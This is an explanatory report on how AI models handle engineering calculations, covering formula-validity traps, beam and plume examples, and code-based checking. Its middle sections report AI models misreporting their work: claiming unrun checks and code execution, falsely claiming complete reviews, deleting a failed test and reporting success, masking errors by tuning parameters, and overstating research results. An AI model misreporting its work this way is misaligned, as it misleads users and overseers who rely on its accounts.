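A warning that the standard formula did not apply added only 8 points at most, while stating the correct formula closed most of the gap. On 17 of the relationships, DeepSeek V4 Flash without reasoning solved 23 percent of the out-of-regime problems unaided, 54 percent with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97 percent when given only the right formula. The model could often do the calculation even when it could not find the right formula in a short list.

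Noticing the problem did not lead to a better answer either. Ran and colleagues prompted DeepSeek to label the standard formula valid or invalid with each answer. It labeled the formula invalid for 32 percent of the problems outside the regime where the formula holds and for 6 percent of those inside, so the labels carried some information. But about half of the wrong answers matched the standard formula's value, whether DeepSeek had labeled the formula valid or invalid.

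These results cast some doubt on IStructE's advice to ask a language model for the procedure and leave the calculation to a human. Models usually calculate correctly when an engineer gives them the right formula, but they are weaker at supplying the formula themselves.

Reasoning greatly reduces this weakness. On 46 traps about regimes of validity, GPT-5.5 solved 78 percent without reasoning and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 57 percent, but both scored between 97 and 99 percent with reasoning. Ran and colleagues did not repeat the test of the 72 relationships on the largest models with reasoning, so it's unclear whether those models would do as well on less familiar formulas. An answer given without reasoning is riskier than the model's headline scores suggest.

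The pattern was similar on the 25 hard mechanics problems by Yang and Wang described earlier. Most wrong answers from the middle-ranked models matched a known textbook shortcut, whereas the two weakest models made errors that mostly fit no recognisable pattern. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in each of three runs, so these particular shortcuts may no longer be a problem for the best current model.

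One of the shortcuts applies to a thin arched strip, clamped at both ends, that suddenly flips to a downward curve when someone presses hard enough on its middle. The shortcut assumes that the strip bends in a single simple shape. In Yang and Wang's worked example, its prediction of the force needed to flip the strip was accurate to within 0.3 percent, but its prediction of the bending moment at the clamps was off by 68 percent. An engineer who compared only the force with a test would have trusted a badly wrong bending moment.

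### A chimney on an overcast night

Almost every attempt at one AtmosCoder-Bench problem failed, and different models went wrong at different points. A chimney 10 m high emits 10 grams an hour of trimethylamine, a fishy-smelling gas. The night is totally overcast and the wind blows at 2 m/s. People can smell the gas at a concentration of 5 × 10⁻⁷ grams per cubic metre. The task is to calculate how far downwind the smell reaches, using the "Pasquill-Gifford (Turner)" coefficients.

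The standard model treats the smoke as a plume that is densest along its centre line and thins out to the sides and vertically in the shape of a bell curve. With the ground reflecting the gas back up, the concentration at ground level directly downwind is

C = Q/(π u σ_y σ_z) × exp(−H²/(2σ_z²)),

where Q is the rate of emission, u the wind speed and H the height of the chimney. The two coefficients σ_y and σ_z measure how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically. Both grow with distance, and how quickly depends on how readily the air mixes.

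Engineers sort atmospheric mixing into classes from A (very unstable) to F (stable). On a clear night, the ground loses heat to the sky and cools the air just above it. This cold air lies beneath warmer air and resists mixing, so conditions are stable. A completely overcast sky reduces the heat loss enough that no cold layer forms, and the air is neutral (class D) at any wind speed. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that a night must be stable and chose class F. Stable air dilutes the plume more slowly, so the formula puts the limit of the smell at about 1.3 km, more than twice the correct distance.

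The next choice is between two published sets of coefficients. Turner's are curves on charts, and the benchmark uses equations fitted to them. For class D, with the distance x in kilometres and the spread in metres, these are σ_y = 68x^0.894 and σ_z = 33.2x^0.725 − 1.7. Briggs published separate formulas for open country, such as σ_y = 0.08x(1 + 0.0001x)^(−1/2), with x in metres. At 500 m from the chimney, Turner's curves give a spread of about 37 m sideways and 18 m vertically, and Briggs's formulas give 39 m and 23 m. Briggs's plume is therefore more dilute at that distance, and the smell reaches 470 m, compared with 545 m using Turner's coefficients.

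GPT-5.5 with reasoning chose the correct class and did the rest of the calculation correctly, but it used Briggs's formulas and said they were Turner's. Of the 23 responses that used Briggs's formulas, 21 called the coefficients Turner's. This is similar to fabricated execution but milder, because the model did a real calculation and misreported which formulas it used. Qwen 3.5 397B, also with reasoning, started from Briggs's formula but replaced the correction in brackets with an invented exponent, σ_y = 0.08x^0.90, which makes the plume little more than half as wide at 500 m. The weakest models lost signs, mixed up units and invented arithmetic.

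Two of the 48 attempts succeeded. The researchers use the problem as an illustration and exclude it from their statistics on the hardest problems, because using another published fit to the same kind of data is not an error of physics. A difference of 14 percent is also small for an estimate of how smoke spreads. The wrong label would cause more trouble in a report, because a reviewer who checked the 470 m against Turner's charts would get 545 m and could not tell from the text why the two differ.

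## Can the model's account of its own work be believed?

GPT-5.5's wrong label in the chimney problem is easy to miss because the answer looks complete, with a formula, a source for the coefficients and a result. Language models usually explain their calculations in a similar way, and the "danger zone" group in Omni Calculator's survey trusted a result if the explanation looked correct.

A model's derivation is good evidence for its answer if somebody checks every line, because correct steps from correct inputs establish the answer however the model arrived at it. An unchecked derivation is much weaker evidence. The explanation is also predicted text, and nothing ensures that it matches what produced the number. The model may write the derivation only after it has answered, describe a method it didn't use, or report a check that never ran.

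### Explanations composed after the answer

In July 2025, the blogger Dr. Drang gave ChatGPT a textbook exercise and described the exchange in *ChatGPT and beam bending redux*. A beam of length L sticks out from a wall and carries a load P at its midpoint. The task is to find how far the free end drops.

ChatGPT correctly answered 5PL³/(48EI). The inner half of the beam acts as a shorter beam with the load at its tip, so the midpoint drops by PL³/(24EI) and tilts by PL²/(8EI). The outer half stays straight at the same tilt, which lowers the free end by another PL²/(8EI) × L/2 = PL³/(16EI). The two drops add up to 5PL³/(48EI).

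Dr. Drang then asked for the derivation. ChatGPT began with the bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam at each point. The moment should be PL/2 at the wall, fall steadily to zero at the load and stay zero from there to the free end. ChatGPT kept it at PL/2 over the whole inner half and used P(L − x) in the outer half, where x is the distance from the wall. It left part of the solution to "standard algebra". When Dr. Drang made it finish, the result differed from its first answer, which was correct. ChatGPT looked for a mistake in the algebra, found none, and replaced the first answer with 11PL³/(48EI).

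The algebra contained no slip, because integrating those wrong moments correctly gives exactly 11PL³/(48EI). A reader who rechecked only the algebra would therefore have confirmed the wrong answer. The units are also right, and the value is below 16PL³/(48EI), the drop with the load at the tip. For a 3-metre length of the steel section used earlier, with 20 kilonewtons at the midpoint, the correct formula gives 3.2 mm and the replacement gives 7.1 mm.

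*Claude tries beam bending* (Dr. Drang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet also gave the right answer at first when a reader, Leon Cowle, gave it the same problem. When asked to explain the answer, Claude began by saying it had made an error. This time the bending moments and the conditions at the wall and the midpoint were correct, but Claude skipped the algebra and arrived at the same wrong value as ChatGPT, 11PL³/(48EI). The simulated student in the truss experiment had disputed the model's answer, but here both models abandoned a correct answer when the user only asked for an explanation.

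ChatGPT's references were no more reliable. It attributed its first answer to five standard books, all of which Dr. Drang owns. Three of them contain a general formula that leads to the answer, but ChatGPT gave the wrong tables and chapters for it. One of the tables, in *Roark's Formulas for Stress and Strain*, has nothing to do with beams. Anyone who followed these references would have found no support for the formula, even though it was correct.

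Both exchanges took place on free accounts in mid-2025. The best current models seldom fail on standard mechanics problems, so they would probably get the derivation for this beam right. On a harder problem, a user could still get a correct number with a derivation that doesn't support it, and might then discard the number when the derivation fails.

### When the stated method differs from the one used

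A model can also describe a sound method that it did not use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

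The mismatch is harmless for a sum that anyone can redo. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes said it had run a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and made up intermediate steps that led there. Engineers give such a hint when they write "I'm expecting about 10 mm" before asking for a deflection, and the derivation they get back may be based more on that figure than on the properties of the beam.

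These findings come from an old, small model answering short questions. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation. Even when a current model reasons at length before replying, its explanation is separate text and can still differ from the work it did.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 session in which a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5, gave its user accurate tables drawn from result files, along with three claims it had made up, including a false description of what a script in the project did. The tone was the same throughout. The user noticed that parts of the account were inconsistent and checked the source documents, after which the model admitted that "the tables were real; the fabrications were mine". Someone who had checked only the tables would have had good reason to trust the rest.

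### Checks that never ran

False accounts of running code are the most misleading kind, because a user who reads that a program confirmed a number has little reason to test it again. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had produced such accounts when it had no means of running the code.

Halstead and Westover give an example from a related model, o3-mini, which they asked to factor 6,340,427 without skipping steps. The summary of its reasoning shows it trying a few shortcuts, recognising that it had skipped steps, and deciding to tell the user that it hadn't. It reported that the number was prime, but 6,340,427 = 1861 × 3407. If the model had given those factors, the user could have checked them with one multiplication. Checking by trial division that a number this size is prime would mean trying more than 350 possible factors,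 so most readers would have little to rely on except the model's assurance that it had skipped no steps.

The software around a model can contribute to the problem. In the test setup of *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a model had to request a tool, wait for the output and then answer. Some older models wrote the request and the final answer in a single response. The software extracted the final answer and stopped without running the tool, so the answer contained only the model's prediction of the result. Commercial models produced 469 faulty runs with no tool call, and this happened in 462 of them. One open model called its tools in 61 percent of runs in this setup, but in 93.5 percent when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

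Language models sometimes present invented output as the result of running code, and users don't always notice. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of real chats, found four conversations in which this happened. Some users confronted the model about such fabrications, while others let them pass. The model's answers to algebra and short coding questions also often left out how it had got the result. Models were still inventing output in August 2026, when two experts confirmed ten cases for *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026).

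Even if a tool runs, it may return nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026) used 1,024 test cases in which the tool never returned a usable result. In 14.1 percent of them, the model either gave a value that the output couldn't support or declined to answer for a made-up reason. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but the rate rose as high as 45.3 percent when the tool reported "ok" and returned a value that was empty, corrupted or out of date. A program that crashes is therefore safer in this respect than one that finishes normally and returns an empty table.

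### Have newer models become more honest?

Developers now check models for false reports before releasing them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now cover such claims in their system cards, the documents that give a new model's test results. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents, helper models it has put to work, without verifying them.

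Some of these tests show large improvements. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of the Fable 5 system card, puts the model's rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

Smyth and colleagues found much less reason for confidence. They asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service, and to report what they had covered. Each collection was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

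In 68 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. In 53 percent of these incomplete reviews it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27 percent it didn't mention the gap. Together, these false claims and omissions ranged from 59 percent of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The figure for Fable 5 was 75 percent, despite the low rate of dishonesty in its system card, so a good result on one honesty test may be a poor predictor of the result on another. The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after changing its training, averaged 94 percent.

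Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the faults the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. An engineer who asks an agent to check a folder of calculations against a design code could be misled by a similar false claim.

These rates would be lower for many everyday tasks, since Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to demand thorough work after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent. That figure excludes milder cases and is a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent did everything it was asked. In one severe case, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported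 the conversion as complete.

### A physics paper in two weeks

A user who knows the subject well can get a lot of work out of a model whose reports are unreliable. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), his guest post on Anthropic's website, describes in unusual detail what went wrong along the way.

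The calculation concerned the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. Physicists describe the spray's shape with a single number, the C-parameter. The standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the calculation was meant to correct the prediction there. Schwartz picked a problem he was confident he could solve himself. He communicated with Claude only through text prompts and never edited a file, though he allowed himself to paste in calculations from GPT and Gemini.

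After three days, Claude had completed 65 of 102 planned tasks and written a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right and the plots matched expectations. A person producing a vibe-coded analysis would have stopped there, but Schwartz read the draft closely. When he questioned a term that looked wrong, Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem". It had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. Later it produced a plot with an attractive uncertainty band. Schwartz had asked for three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had dropped one as too large and then smoothed the curve.

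The most serious error was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice the error immediately and needed hours to confirm it. Before he found it, he had repeatedly asked Claude to look for mistakes until it reported no more. Once he told Claude which part was wrong and asked for a derivation from first principles, it corrected the formula and redid the calculations that depended on it.

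He found other faults in several different ways.

| What Claude had done | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Announced that a stage was finished after 7 of its 14 tasks | Schwartz noticed that half the tasks were missing |
| Put formulas in the draft that differed from its own notes | He had Claude compare the draft with each file of notes |
| Wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper | He challenged the documents |
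| Asserted that a quantity grew in proportion to another, when it grew with the square | The setup looked wrong, so he asked for a fresh derivation |
| Simplified a formula in the code until it no longer described the physics | Hours of debugging |
| Left out terms that GPT and Gemini also missed | He went through the calculations himself |

The test of the simplified formula is an example of a check that can't fail. The formula multiplied a known result by a correction factor, so setting the factor to 1 was bound to return the known result. Claude could truthfully have reported that the formula agreed with the known result even if the correction was wrong.

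Schwartz also asked for checks that are standard in his field, such as whether the new formula reduces to older results in the limits where it should. Claude had not identified which checks to do. Once he named them, it did each one in about five minutes; he thinks a student new to them might have needed two weeks. Every check revealed mistakes in the equations or the code.

He lists honest verification among the things Claude is bad at, because it writes "verified" when it hasn't checked. Written instructions to show each calculation or admit not knowing helped a little, but not enough. Having GPT and Claude check each other's work helped more, and GPT solved one integral that Claude had got wrong.

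After more than 110 drafts, Schwartz had a paper that he considers a valuable contribution and that other physicists are using. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a graduate student. By that estimate, the work went roughly six to eleven times faster than it would have if he had worked alone. This is one researcher's guess about one project, but even a much smaller gain would be worth having.

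Much of the gain depended on his expertise. He recognised a suspicious term, knew which limits to test and could confirm that the central formula was wrong. When he asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, they all failed. Models have improved since Opus 4.5, and some of these errors may now be rare. A user without his knowledge would still have had to decide whether to believe a professional-looking draft, and Claude's assurances would have been misleading.

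### Write-ups that overstate the results

Newer models have also overstated the results of research they did on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training a language model. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both wrote reports implying they had succeeded.

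Part of the apparent success came from repeating nearly identical training runs many times, which made a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even when the method has no effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measurements, and Sol's report left its reruns out.

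Both reports also described in detail methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they relied on. Owen and Bye note that the reports weren't directly untrue, so a reader could have checked every sentence and still formed the wrong impression.

Other AI-written research has similar problems. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that none of the 135 papers assessed met all the criteria that scientists had set.

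An engineering analysis can overstate its result in the same way if an agent tries several weather classes, mesh sizes or load cases and reports only the one that meets the limit. Every line of the reported calculation may still be correct. Owen and Bye had the transcripts of the agents' work, which showed the repeated runs, but a reader who has only the final report cannot tell how many other calculations the agent ran first.

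## What does moving the calculation into code change?

A reader who has only the final report must rely on the model's account of its work. With a saved program, the reader relies on that account much less, because anyone can run the program and see what it returns. Code was originally used so that the language model didn't have to do the arithmetic, and in 2022 this made answers much more accurate. The strongest models now calculate almost as well in prose, so with them the main benefit of code is that other people can check the result.

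### Program-aided prompting

Two papers from November 2022 proposed an approach often called program-aided prompting. The language model writes a short program, and an interpreter, the software that executes programs, does the calculation. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) showed a model a few examples solved this way before giving it a new problem. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The solution names the three numbers and uses those names to write the multiplication and subtraction. It doesn't include the answer, $8, which the interpreter calculates.

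OpenAI's Codex model solved 72.0 percent of a set of school word problems when it wrote programs and 65.6 percent when it reasoned in prose. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex still solved 61.2 percent with programs, but only 23.1 percent in prose. In 16 of the 25 problems they examined, its prose reasoning was nearly the same for the large numbers as for the small ones, so its errors were mostly in the arithmetic.

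*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) points out that prose is also poorly suited to repetitive calculations. Errors build up when a language model works through many steps in prose, whereas a program can do 50 additions in a loop a few lines long. Across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions, models scored about 12 percentage points higher on average when they wrote programs than when they reasoned in prose.

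The gap between programs and prose was already closing on easy problems. When Chen and colleagues tried GPT-4 on the school problems, it scored 97.2 percent with programs and 92.0 percent in prose. On questions about company accounts, where the numbers can run into millions, it scored 74.0 percent with programs and 58.2 percent in prose.

Neither method checks whether the model chose the right formula. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that an interpreter runs a wrong program as written, so a mistake in translating the problem into code carries into the result.

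### A beam calculation from June 2023

A short exchange with ChatGPT shows which errors code removes and which it leaves. In June 2023, Dr. Drang asked how far a simply supported steel beam sags at the middle ("simply supported" means that it rests freely on a support at each end). The beam is 24 feet long, carries 2,000 pounds per foot and has I = 100 in⁴. According to *ChatGPT and beam bending*, the model gave the correct formula, δ = 5wL⁴/(384EI), and a standard stiffness for steel, E = 29,000 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch). It then put in the numbers as they stood,

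δ = (5 × 2000 × 24⁴)/(384 × 29,000 × 100),

and reported 1.79 inches.

The arithmetic in that answer is wrong, because the expression equals 2.98. The expression also mixes feet with inches and pounds with kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds), so 2.98 isn't the sag in inches. With every quantity in kips and inches, the sag is 5.15 inches.

An ordinary program fixes only the arithmetic. If someone types ChatGPT's expression into Python, it returns 2.98, which is a precise answer to the wrong sum. To fix the units as well, the program has to carry them along with the numbers. This version uses Pint, a free Python library that attaches a unit to each quantity:

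```python
import pint
u = pint.UnitRegistry()

w = 2000 * u.lbf / u.ft     # load per foot
L = 24 * u.ft               # span
E = 29000 * u.ksi           # stiffness of steel
I = 100 * u.inch**4         # property of the cross-section

sag = 5 * w * L**4 / (384 * E * I)
print(f"{sag.to('inch'):.2f}")
```

It prints `5.15 inch`. The user enters each value in whatever unit the drawing or handbook gives, and the library does the conversion.

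A check of dimensions alone would have missed ChatGPT's mistake. Such a check asks only whether the result is a length, a force or some other kind of quantity. The units in the mixed expression combine to

(lb/ft) × ft⁴ ÷ (kip/in² × in⁴) = lb·ft³/(kip·in²).

Pounds and kips are both forces, so they cancel, and a length cubed divided by a length squared is a length, as it should be. One of these odd units, though, is 12³/1000 = 1.728 inches. ChatGPT's answer of 2.98 was correct in that unit, but ChatGPT labeled it inches. The correct value in inches is 2.98 × 1.728 = 5.15.

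Unit-aware code catches errors that change the kind of quantity being calculated. If the program had `L**3` instead of `L**4`, the result would be a pure number, and trying to convert it to inches would stop the program with an error. The program would still run if the factor of 5 were missing, because the result would still be a length.

Tracking units also doesn't reveal a wrong assumption about the supports. If the builders fix both ends of this beam rigidly into walls, it sags only 1.03 inches, but the program still prints 5.15 without a warning.

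The formula also assumes that the steel stays elastic, meaning it springs back when the load comes off. A standard rolled section with this value of I is at least about 8 inches deep, so on simple supports the bending stress at the middle would be at least 69 ksi. Common US structural steel starts to deform permanently at 50 ksi, so a real beam would sag further than the formula predicts and could collapse. This doesn't matter for testing a chatbot, but an engineer who used the program for a design would get the same `5.15 inch`.

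Exact arithmetic can even move an answer further from the truth. In the same post, Dr. Drang asked ChatGPT about a 12-foot beam that sticks out from a wall and carries 10,000 pounds at its midpoint. The correct deflection at the free end is 1.07 inches. ChatGPT used the formula for a load at the tip, miscalculated, and answered 1.62 inches. The arithmetic error partly offset the error from the wrong formula, so running that formula in code would have given a worse answer, 3.43 inches.

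### What else the program fixes

Current models rarely make mistakes as crude as the ones models made in 2023, but a program still has some advantages that don't depend on how well the model calculates.

Moving a calculation into code makes it easier to repeat. When Dr. Drang objected to the formula for the second beam, ChatGPT applied the same formula to the same inputs and got different numbers. A saved program returns the same result each time, unless it draws random numbers or somebody updates a library it uses. The user has to keep the file, because the model may use a different method or default value if asked for the program again.

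Programs also carry iterative calculations through to the end. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, give the example of water flowing through a pipe 0.15 metres wide. The engineer needs the friction factor f, which determines how much pressure the flow loses. The standard equation is

1/√f = −2 log₁₀[(ε/D)/3.7 + 2.51/(Re√f)],

where ε is the roughness of the pipe wall (0.000045 m), D is the diameter and Re, here 100,000, is the Reynolds number, which describes how turbulent the flow is. Because f appears on both sides, the solver guesses a value, calculates a new one from the right-hand side and repeats. Starting from 0.0200, this gives 0.01943, then 0.01947, then 0.01947 again. Stopping after the first pass would do little harm here, but in the earlier problem about charged particles it put the answer well off. A loop continues until the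 change is smaller than a limit that the programmer sets, and anyone can read that limit in the code.

Keeping the inputs in one place makes them easier to check and change. In the beam program, a reviewer can compare four lines with the drawings. In a written derivation, the span may appear as 24 feet at the top and 288 inches further down, and a person who corrects one can easily miss the other. AtmosCoder-Bench requires models to declare every given value as a named input and to write out every unit conversion. It also forbids putting a precomputed answer in the program. Otherwise, a model could predict a number as text and write code that only prints it.

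Arithmetic done in code has limited precision. Standard computer numbers carry about 16 significant digits, far more than a beam calculation needs, but subtracting two nearly equal numbers can lose most of them. *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar, 2026) illustrates this with the quadratic formula. For x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0, the usual version of the formula in Python gives −7.45 × 10⁻⁹ for the root nearest zero. The correct value is −1.00 × 10⁻⁸, so the result is off by about a quarter even though the formula is mathematically correct.

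Rearranging the expression to avoid the subtraction fixes the problem. Models can do this, but they often change the expression's meaning. About 46 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's rewrites dropped part of the expression, altered its value or narrowed the range of inputs it accepts. Nguyen and colleagues designed their expressions to be awkward, so the rate would be lower for ordinary formulas. Herbie, a program built for this task, improved 93.7 percent of the expressions, while the four language models between them improved 67.2 percent.

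### Direct answers compared with a solver

In January 2026, Kodathala and Vunnam measured how much models improve when code does the calculation for them. They gave 100 engineering problems from seven fields to six models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Each model answered in two ways. In the direct test, it had to return only a number. In the assisted test, it wrote the equation in the form f(x) = 0 and suggested a starting value, and a conventional program found x by the Newton–Raphson method. This method repeatedly replaces x with x − f(x)/f′(x), where f′ is the slope of f, until the value settles.

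Each answer's score was its relative error, the distance from the reference value divided by the reference value. Mean errors for the direct answers ranged from 0.765 for GPT-5.1 to 1.237 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so even the best model was off by 76.5 percent on average. With the solver, the models' mean errors fell by 67.9 to 81.8 percent, to between 0.225 and 0.301. Flash-Lite went from the highest mean error to the lowest, which suggests that setting up an equation and solving it are different skills.

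The average hides large differences between fields.

| Field | Problems | Mean error, direct | Mean error, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics (diode circuits) | 16 | 5.098 | 0.353 |
| Chemical engineering | 12 | 0.457 | 0.387 |
| Thermodynamics | 16 | 0.389 | 0.390 |
| Orbital mechanics | 16 | 0.301 | 0.273 |
| Heat transfer | 11 | 0.272 | 0.166 |
| Structural engineering | 13 | 0.223 | 0.128 |
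| Fluid mechanics | 16 | 0.080 | 0.074 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the diode circuits. Across the other 84 problems, the mean error falls by only roughly 16 percent, from about 0.28 to 0.24.

The diode result is hard to believe. For the voltages, resistances and diodes that Kodathala and Vunnam describe, the voltage across the diode lies between about 0.46 and 0.84 volts. Someone who answered 0.7 volts every time would never be wrong by more than about 51 percent, yet the models' average error was 510 percent. That is too large to be ordinary imprecision, but a few wildly wrong answers or faulty reference values could explain it.

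Other parts of the design make the comparison less informative. The reference answers have only three decimal places, and some of the gas volumes are around 0.001, where rounding alone can shift the value by tens of percent. That may be one reason the solver made no difference in thermodynamics. The solver also stopped when it came within 0.0001 of the known correct answer, which a real user would not have. The direct prompt did not allow written working, so it tested something closer to guessing than to a normal chat reply.

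The gap between code and prose is far smaller when models can show their working. On AtmosCoder-Bench, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored only two points higher in code than in prose, although that removed nearly half of its failures. So for a strong model, the main reason to use code is that other people can check the calculation.

### Accuracy and auditability

Accuracy is how often a method gives the right number, while auditability is how easily another person can check a particular number. A model that solves 97 percent of its problems is accurate, but someone reading a single report can't tell from that figure whether the number in the report is wrong.

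The program gave no warning that it used the wrong formula for the beam with fixed ends, but a reader who has the code can find the error. They can see `5 * w * L**4 / (384 * E * I)`, recognise the formula for simple supports and compare it with the drawing. If the report says only "the beam sags 5.15 inches", they can't tell what supports the model assumed.

Code can make a calculation easier to audit without making it much more accurate. In fluid mechanics, the solver reduced the mean error only from 0.080 to 0.074. But code can show how the model interpreted an ambiguous question. Kodathala and Vunnam's question about the water pipe calls the pipe "smooth" and then gives a roughness. A reply of 0.0195 doesn't show how the model dealt with this. The equation they expected the model to write contains the term `(0.000045/0.15)/3.7`, so it includes the roughness. For a perfectly smooth wall,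 the friction factor would be 0.0180, about 8 percent lower. If the equation is included, an engineer who knows the pipe can check in seconds whether it treats the wall correctly.

Code can also have the opposite effect, making answers more accurate but explanations weaker. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, with and without a tool for running Python. They chose problems where code helps but can't supply the whole solution. With Python, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 67.5 to 71.9 percent and o4-mini's from 45.1 to 64.4 percent.

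They then took the problems that the models had answered correctly and compared the reasoning in the solutions written with and without Python. An AI judge, GPT-5, picked the solution with fewer faults in logic, assumptions, strategy or algebra. For five of the seven models, it more often picked the one written without Python. For GPT-5's own solutions, the split was 56 to 44 percent. For Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, it more often picked the one written with Python. The effect is therefore neither universal nor large, but for most models it grew as they ran code more often. A typical fault was to try many values and present the smallest result as the minimum, without showing that nothing smaller exists.

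An engineer could get the same kind of answer about a crane that travels along a beam. The model's program tries ten crane positions and picks the largest bending moment, which appears in the reply as "the maximum". A reader would have to see the code to know that it skipped every position in between. As more of the reasoning moves into code, a report without the code leaves out more of the argument.

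### Code that nobody keeps

Many chat products run code without the user asking for it. According to OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT writes and runs Python for some data-analysis tasks. The page advises users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before they rely on the result. Anthropic tells developers who use its code tool that Claude runs code when a request benefits from it and otherwise answers directly, though a user can add an instruction such as "run code to verify this". A single conversation may therefore contain some numbers calculated by code and others that the model wrote directly.

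According to Coursera, a "View analysis" button at the end of a ChatGPT reply shows the code and lets the user copy it. The code may remain in the chat log longer than the measurements it read and the tables it produced. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation warns that the sandboxes OpenAI offers to developers expire after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI then discards their contents and can't recover them.

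If ChatGPT runs the beam program in such a sandbox, its answer of 5.15 inches is as accurate as one from a saved program. But if the user reports only the number, readers have no way to check it.

If the original code is gone, a model asked for it later has to write a new program, which may use a different formula or different defaults. If the new program also returns 5.15, that is some evidence for the number, but it doesn't show how the first program worked. If it returns 1.03, nobody can tell whether the first program contained a mistake or used a different assumption about the supports.

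Saving the last block of code may not be enough either. ChatGPT runs Python in a notebook that keeps values in memory from one step to the next. If an early step sets the span to 24 feet and a later one calculates the sag, the later step won't run on its own. A notebook can also hold an old value that the user thinks they have replaced. The user should save every step along with the input files and run the whole calculation from a clean start on their own machine. They should do this while the original session is still available, so they can compare the two if the new run fails or returns a different number.

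## What goes wrong in code that runs?

A program can run without error and still be wrong, like the beam program that assumed the wrong supports. Several studies have measured how often this happens with programs written by language models. The rates vary widely with the model and with how much of the method the request specifies.

### Safety calculators for a building site

Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, tested how language models handle the kind of request that someone on a building site might type into a phone. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 150 requests for small safety tools, 50 each in the voices of a safety manager who cites regulations, a hurried foreman, and a worker who leaves out important details. Three other models each wrote a Python script for every request. Uddin ran all 450 scripts and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge whether each one correctly applied the construction rules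 of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

Of the 450 scripts, 66 crashed and 384 ran. Among those that ran, 174 (45.3 percent) contained a silent error.

| Model | Scripts | Ran | Ran with a silent error | Ran and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 150 | 102 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 150 | 142 | 80 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 150 | 140 | 58 | 82 |
| Total | 450 | 384 | 174 | 210 |

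A user learns little about whether a script is correct from seeing it run. Of the 450 scripts in this collection, 210 (47 percent) were correct. Of the 384 that ran, 210 (55 percent) were correct. The share rises so little because nearly three-quarters of the incorrect scripts also ran. GPT-4o mini's scripts crashed least often and had the most silent errors, so its users would have had the least warning.

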